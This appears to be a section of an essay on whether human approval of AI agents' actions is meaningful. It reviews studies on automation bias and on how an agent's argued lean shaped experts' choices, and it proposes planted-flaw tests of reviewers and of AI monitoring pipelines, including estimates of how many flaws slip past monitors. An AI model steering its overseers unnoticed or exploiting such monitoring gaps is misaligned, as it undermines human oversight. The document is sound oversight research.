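Making a payment request complete and accurate achieves nothing if a treasurer would approve the payment whatever the request contained. Researchers have measured how often people reject bad advice from machines, mostly in medicine and aviation. They know much less about people who approve the actions of AI agents.

### What makes a decision meaningful

A person who approves or refuses a proposal makes a meaningful decision if all of these are true:

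- She is competent, so she knows what a bad payment looks like and how to check for one.
- She has time to make that check.
- She can see evidence that the agent didn't select.
- She can refuse without being punished for it, for example by a manager who blames her for the delay.
- Her answer would be different if the proposal were bad.

A company can arrange the first four, but the last depends on what the treasurer does. Even with good training, an hour to spare, the whole file and a patient manager, she could still approve a payment to a thief. Someone could also meet Zheng and colleagues' conditions for substantive approval and still approve every proposal.

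A company can test the last condition by comparing the share of bad proposals the treasurer refuses (her catch rate, *c*) with the share of good proposals she refuses (her rate of wrongful refusals, *r*). Her decisions separate good proposals from bad ones only if *c* is greater than *r*. If she refuses 6 per cent of both, her decisions are no better than refusing 6 per cent of all proposals at random.

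Asking people whether they decided for themselves is not a reliable substitute for measuring how often they reject bad proposals. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it.

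### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code accepted more than nine in ten of its permission prompts, and critics of human approval often cite figures like this. But an approval rate depends on how many proposals were bad as well as on how carefully people checked them. If 1 per cent of payments are bad, four very different treasurers would have these approval rates:

| Treasurer | Bad payments rejected | Good payments refused | Approval rate |
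|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Checks carefully but is cautious | 70% | 5% | 94% |
| Refuses at random | 6% | 6% | 94% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect treasurer approves payments at almost the same rate as the one who never looks, and the careful treasurer approves them at the same rate as the one who refuses at random. Looking only at refusals can also mislead a manager. Only about one in eight of the careful treasurer's refusals would be of a bad payment, because good payments are so much more common. A manager who counted the other seven as failures might discipline a treasurer who was doing useful work.

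An approval rate is informative once the company knows from another source how many proposals were bad. If a treasurer approved 1,000 payments in a row and investigators find that 1 per cent of payments were fraudulent, she almost certainly approved several fraudulent ones.

### The Anthropic study

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin of how often experts side with an AI agent when there is no single right answer. They recruited 50 people with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend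 whether to expand or end the programme.

Each participant had to make four choices about the analysis. For example, they could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and could assess all the cooperative's farms or only some of them (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Experts could defend either option for each choice. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour each time, and instructions hidden from participants required it to make the best honest case for that option. The agent wasn't allowed to distort the data, and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

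Participants chose the option their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The rate ranged from 81 per cent when choosing which farms to include to 92 per cent when choosing how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

Some participants had taken a side before the agent argued for one. They switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 per cent when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

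The agent's lean had a weaker and less certain effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured ending it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was not statistically significant in the study's main analysis (p = 0.069) but was in a simpler one (p = 0.037). By that stage participants had a numerical estimate and a threshold for judging it, which left less room for opinion. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on those choices alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

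Afterwards, 77 per cent of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer, and about half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The study measured how often people's choices matched a randomly assigned lean. Because the assignment was random, we can be confident that the lean affected the choices, but we can't tell why. Some participants may have found the argument convincing, while others may have gone along with it because they saw no reason to object. As TecnoAndroid points out, following a sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up your independence. The study also doesn't measure how often people reject bad proposals, because neither option was bad.

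The study has other limits. It used one task, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents strong leans, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary work. They registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Another 11 people chose to work without an agent, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. But those 11 were less experienced on average, so this doesn't prove that the agent prevented errors.

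For the invented company, the result applies more closely to the purchasing manager than to the treasurer. The treasurer's question about whether a bank account is genuine has a right answer, while the manager has to choose among several reasonable suppliers. The study suggests that her agent's preference would often determine which one she picks.

### Catch rates when there is a right answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked, using a standard scale. An AI system appeared to suggest a rating for each X-ray, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong.

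| Radiologists' experience | Gave the right rating when the suggestion was wrong | Gave a wrong rating when the suggestion was right |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 20% | 20% |
| Moderate | 25% | 19% |
| Most | 46% | 18% |

The first column of figures shows roughly how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, and the second shows how often they rejected right ones. The true rates for wrong suggestions may be somewhat higher, since a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating. The least experienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions no more often than they rejected right ones. The most experienced corrected more than twice as many of the wrong suggestions, proportionally, as the least experienced did, but still failed to correct over half.

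Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice and scored 85 per cent on average. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and averaged 73 per cent. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by more than 20 points. Most of these doctors evidently still resisted much of the bad advice.

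People without relevant expertise seem to do much worse. TecnoAndroid describes research from July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, who gave 3,132 people difficult questions along with wrong AI suggestions. Participants could always answer that they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what people achieved without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. Anthropic's paid testers also did poorly, with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent.

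These numbers come from different tasks, so their average would be a poor guide to how often a treasurer rejects bad proposals. But they give us reason to doubt that being qualified and paying attention is enough for a reviewer to catch most of them.

### Good agents and rare mistakes

A treasurer who sees one fraudulent payment in 100 has a harder job than most people in these experiments, who saw wrong suggestions much more often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. People stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything.

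The same thing happens to professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 X-rays showing cancer into the normal workload of a breast screening clinic over several months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When they read the same X-rays in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

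Better advice can also make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications with help from AI systems of different quality. Those with the better system put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. This fits the prediction in Aghion and Tirole's model that a principal checks a better-informed agent less. Checking less is a sensible choice in the model, but it made the recruiters less accurate.

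A mediocre tool can also harm skilled people's performance the most. The Transmitter reports that when 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the tool.

### Green's review of oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others demand that human involvement be meaningful. Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They often wrongly defer to algorithms or wrongly overrule them.

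Green also argues that these policies make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm. An agency can answer any complaint by pointing to the official who signs the decision, which puts that official in Elish's moral crumple zone.

He wants the agency to show beforehand that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that there is evidence people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public should then be able to review and reject that justification. He does not conclude that governments should remove the officials. A company could apply the same evidence requirement to its payments agent by measuring the treasurer's catch rate before relying on her approval.

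Green's conclusion is well supported for the systems he considered, but much of the evidence comes from experiments on predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Participants usually had no more information than the algorithm. A treasurer who can get more information by phoning the supplier is in a better position.

### When review helped

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Nobody had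 told the staff about the fault, but they had spoken to the callers and could look up other records, so they had reasons to doubt a score that didn't fit.

A later study of the same hotline, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), found that staff also reduced a racial disparity. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, and the staff's decisions reduced that gap to 9 points.

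*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. This supports sending people decisions when they know, or can find out, something the agent can't.

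### Judging first and waiting

One common remedy is to have people make their own judgment before they see the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it to appear, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation, but they still followed it fairly often. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The designs also helped mainly people who enjoy thinking hard about problems, so they might not help someone who is tired.

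Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer has a drawback that catch rates don't measure. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. People seem to defend an answer once they have committed to it.

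Judging first may still be worthwhile. Suppose it raises the share of frauds the treasurer catches from 30 to 45 per cent, but also raises the share of legitimate payments she wrongly refuses from 5 to 10 per cent. For the 480,000-euro payment, with a 1 per cent chance of fraud, the extra catches save 720 euros on average and the extra refusals cost 99. She should therefore judge first if the additional time costs less than about 620 euros.

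In the Anthropic study, participants who had already taken a side still switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed. The study didn't test the effect of requiring people to take a side early, because participants chose for themselves whether to do so. But it suggests that a first opinion is easy to change when an agent argues well against it, which is a reason not to expect too much from such a requirement.

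An enforced pause takes less effort than a written judgment, but Buçinca and colleagues' results support it only weakly because they mainly report the three designs together. A pause gives people time to check a proposal but no reason to do so. Someone who just waits thirty seconds for a button to become active wouldn't discover that a bank account is false.

### A second reviewer

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, and as likely to miss a problem it hadn't reported. Two people would catch far more errors than one if they worked independently, but both crew members were looking at the same display, and each may have expected the other to check.

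In that experiment, training helped more than adding a second person. People who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many problems that the computer had failed to report. For the treasurer, training might help with a false account in the request, but not with a fraudulent payment that the software never escalated.

A second reviewer can also be an AI system that looks only for faults. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested one at OpenAI on code, including code in which people had planted bugs. The AI critic found more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. This is promising for the rival case that a purchasing manager might ask for, although bugs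 in code are easier to verify than a supplier's bank details.

### Sending fewer requests, and making refusal easy

Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how doctors at a group of clinics responded to automated reminders in patients' records. For each additional reminder a doctor received during a visit, the chance that they acted on one fell by about 30 per cent. It fell further when reminders were repeated. Doctors who received more reminders may have had sicker patients and less time, so the study can't show that cutting the number of reminders would restore their attention. It is still the most direct evidence here for sending people less.

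Sending fewer requests should also help because it makes bad ones less rare. Suppose the treasurer receives 40 payments a day, three of them to changed accounts, and each of those three carries a 1 per cent risk of fraud while the rest carry none. About one payment in 1,300 is fraudulent if she reviews all 40, compared with one in 100 if she reviews only the three. The experiments on rare targets suggest that she would miss fewer fraudulent payments in the shorter queue.

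The way a company handles refusals also affects how often people reject bad proposals. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. People who had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to mark the errors. Sato's draft protocol also makes refusing more work than approving, but a company can fix this at almost no cost.

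### Tests with planted flaws

A company can't learn from these experiments how its own treasurer performs, but it could test her by planting bad proposals among her real ones and counting how many she rejects. The software has to block planted payments even if she approves them. It should also record how many good payments she refuses, because someone who refuses everything would reject every planted one.

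The US Transportation Security Administration routinely tests airport screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray feeds and recording how often the screeners spot them. Pistillo and colleagues give this as a precedent for testing people who review AI agents. They also cite clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Laboratories that do badly face sanctions.

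Both precedents also show that such a test can overstate how well people perform. Screeners know that weapons may appear on their screens, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people behave differently when they suspect a test. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Laboratories are tested on few samples, usually five at a time, and pass if they get at least four right. A laboratory that is right only 60 per cent of the time would pass about a third of these tests by luck.

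Apollo tested Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review by planting failures in records of agents' work. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues reported that nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what AI companies' monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers doesn't fill this gap, because those testers approved commands in a coding tool and were not the company's own safety reviewers.

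They propose planting flaws across all of an AI company's agent activity, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and counting how many get past both monitors and people. This measures the whole system, which can be much weaker than any part of it. Suppose that monitors cover 95 per cent of activity and flag 83 per cent of the flaws they see, that half of the flagged flaws reach a person, and that people recognise 60 per cent of those. The company would catch

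0.95 × 0.83 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 24 per cent

of the flaws. Better reviewers would help, but even perfect ones would raise this only to 39 per cent, because most of the flaws would never reach them.

### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose the company wants to know whether the treasurer catches 30 or 60 per cent of bad payments. Asking her is nearly as good as holding the payment if she catches 60 per cent, but clearly worse if she catches 30 per cent.

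With 20 planted payments, the company could conclude that her rejection rate is 60 per cent if she rejects at least ten. If her true rate were 30 per cent, she would reach ten by chance about 5 per cent of the time. If it were 60 per cent, she would fall short about 13 per cent of the time. With 30 planted payments and a threshold of 14, each mistake would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

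Thirty cases are enough to choose between those two rates but not to measure her rate precisely. If she rejects nine of the 30, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 per cent. Comparing two groups takes more cases. Suppose half the company's reviewers judge first and half don't. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 30 and 60 per cent, each group needs about 42 planted payments, or somewhat more if a few people review most of them.

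The planted payments also have to be rare, or they will make her more alert than usual. If one request in 20 is planted, 30 planted payments require 600 requests. That would take three working weeks for a treasurer who receives 40 requests a day, but 200 working days for one who receives three. A company that has reduced her workload will find it harder to measure how well she does. It could combine results from several reviewers or companies, or plant a larger share of cases and treat the result as an upper limit on how often she normally catches bad payments.

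This difficulty is much greater for the decisions that AI companies might reserve for people. An executive who makes five such decisions a month would need ten years to see 30 planted proposals if they were planted at the same rate. AI companies could instead hold exercises in which executives judge altered versions of past proposals. The executives would know they were being tested, so a bad score would be strong evidence of a problem, but a good score would prove little.
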